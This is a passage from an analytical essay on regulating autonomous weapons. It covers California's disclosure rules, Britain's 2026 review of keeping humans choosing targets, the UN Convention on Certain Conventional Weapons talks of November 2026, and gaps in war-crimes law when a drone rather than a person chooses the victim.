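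California also requires more disclosure than any of the military rules do. Each year a police force must publish a summary of how it used each type of equipment, the complaints it received, the results of internal audits, any violations of the policy, the costs and the quantity it holds. It must hold a public meeting within 30 days of publishing it. The governing body reviews the policy every year and can withdraw approval for equipment whose use has broken the rules.

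A yearly summary would not include the video or how many seconds the chief took to decide, so it cannot replace an engagement record. But residents would at least learn from it that an attack had happened, and the governing body could then ask for the evidence.

### Britain's debate about who chooses the target

British policy is worded as loosely as the Pentagon's. A 2022 defence paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* takes this to mean that a person should make the decision to kill, but points out that "appropriate" could mean almost anything.

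In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its autonomous-systems rules, which it considered out of date. By June, officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, said commanders might sometimes need to be able to take the human out of the decision. The government still said it did not intend to develop weapons that kill without human control.

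The official's argument is strongest for missile defence, and it doesn't show that every weapon needs the same autonomy. The Pentagon's exemptions show how a government can keep an exception narrow by limiting it to supervised defence against equipment. Carns's condition that an exception be needed leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

Sir David Omand, who ran the British intelligence agency GCHQ in the 1990s, has changed his mind about whether machines can meet the legal test. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants or show the proportionality the law requires. In 2026 he told The Guardian that AI could now supply a moral framework for such weapons, according to Mail.ru News. Software could check the same things a drone operator does: whether the target is lawful and correctly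 identified, and whether civilians would die. Omand said this would put the ethics armed forces already use into a form a machine could apply.

Omand said he changed his mind because drones and hypersonic missiles have made war faster, and because AI may have given states a way to make drones act ethically. The speed of war explains why a government might want such software, but it isn't evidence that the software works. Omand's proposal resembles Arkin's governor and depends just as heavily on accurate identification. To support his claim, the ministry would need to test the software on ambiguous scenes, including people who surrender or who carry tools that look like rifles.

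Omand thinks a machine could attack lawful targets, including people, while remaining under some form of human control. He urged governments to build the moral component into such weapons before versions without it exist. His view therefore supports a software check much more clearly than it supports removing the human choice of target.

Critics of the review raise legal and practical objections. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, told reporters that the change could strain the rules on responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, urge limits on the new government, which shares its predecessor's enthusiasm for military AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, says the ministry fails to record civilian harm. If Overton is right, the ministry could take the choice of target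 away from humans and have no reliable way to tell whether more civilians died as a result.

By late November the minister for defence readiness and industry, Luke Pollard, was using the language of 2022 again. He told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He was referring to weapons that themselves detect, select and engage targets, so a government could keep that promise and still drop the requirement that a person choose each target.

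### What the UN experts agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The convention's 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its texts have therefore grown by small additions to phrases that no member would veto.

The expert group agreed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In its 2023 report, it said states should, when necessary, "limit the types of targets that the system can engage" and its "duration, geographical scope, and scale". These are the terms of an area permit. The lieutenant at dusk could meet all of them without seeing the person on the road. Because the limits apply only "when necessary", each state can also decide whether she has to meet them.

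The group's more recent drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners want, and takes its flexibility from the British policy. It would require approval for each attack only if a state decided that the context called for it.

The report the group adopted in September kept references to human control and judgement but dropped traceability, as Human Rights Watch noted. A commander could comply with the remaining text without keeping any records that would let an investigator verify her compliance.

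### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

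Diplomats told The News International that several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure (*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The group must also consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and whether states need to codify or develop it.

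That last task matters because states disagree about whether the law has a gap. Britain had previously considered existing law sufficient, yet it joined the consensus. Ukraine supported a binding protocol or was willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, even though its forces have reportedly tested drones that choose targets. A country under attack may want such weapons as long as its enemy has them, but still prefer that neither side had them.

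In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If the ban applied only to weapons with all five features, adding an abort button would exempt a weapon.

The ICRC wants much stricter rules. A News reported that it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under this proposal, the lieutenant's permit at dusk would not make the depot robot lawful, however carefully she drew the map. Her approval at 02:10 might make it lawful, because she would then have chosen the target.

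Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant achievement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, agreed, but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. She also regretted that procedural disputes had kept members from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing convention. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

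In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, but supporters of a treaty lack the consensus that the convention requires. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single state could block the result. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

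### When nobody chose the victim

The expert group must now consider whether the law needs to change. The best argument that it does concerns intent, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz made it about the Zaporizhzhia strike. The International Criminal Court's treaty makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted such knowledge as requiring near certainty.

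Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to hunt trucks, and it attacks a school bus. She did not mean to hit the bus, and if the drone makes such a mistake once in 100 flights, she did not know that it would happen. Prosecutors can also charge commanders with failing to prevent or punish crimes by their forces, but only if someone under their command committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. The programmer did not choose the bus and may never have heard of the mission. So a court may find that a death was unlawful but that no one had the guilty mind the crime requires.

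States that oppose new law reply that people and governments remain responsible under existing law. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, including an officer's launch of the drone, and may owe compensation even if nobody intended the harm. The law also forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and requires anyone who plans an attack to take precautions. An officer who launched the drone over a town without checking for buses could have broken those duties before it found a target. Many countries' military codes allow punishment for negligence even if an international court cannot convict the officer of a war crime.

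This reply is sound, but it changes what the victims get. State responsibility usually leads to payment or an apology, and only if the state admits what happened or another state can hold it accountable. Negligence carries a lighter penalty than a war crime, and the commander's own army normally has to bring the charge. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, so their own military courts matter even more.

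The gap also shrinks as the number of launches grows. With one flight, the commander accepts a 1% chance of a wrong attack. If she orders 100 such flights and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. By then she knows, in any ordinary sense, that her orders will kill the wrong people. A prosecutor could argue that the campaign meets the test of near certainty even though no single launch does. Judges would still have to accept that knowing the campaign will kill an unidentified civilian amounts to directing an attack at civilians, and the defence would argue that every drone was aimed at trucks.

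A firing permit for each target avoids most of this difficulty, because a person chose the target and a court can ask what that person saw. Where governments allow an area permit instead, they could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon in reckless disregard of the risk to civilians. Prosecutors would then need to prove what the commander knew about the weapon's error rate and the people in the area, which the UN experts' September text doesn't require any army to record.
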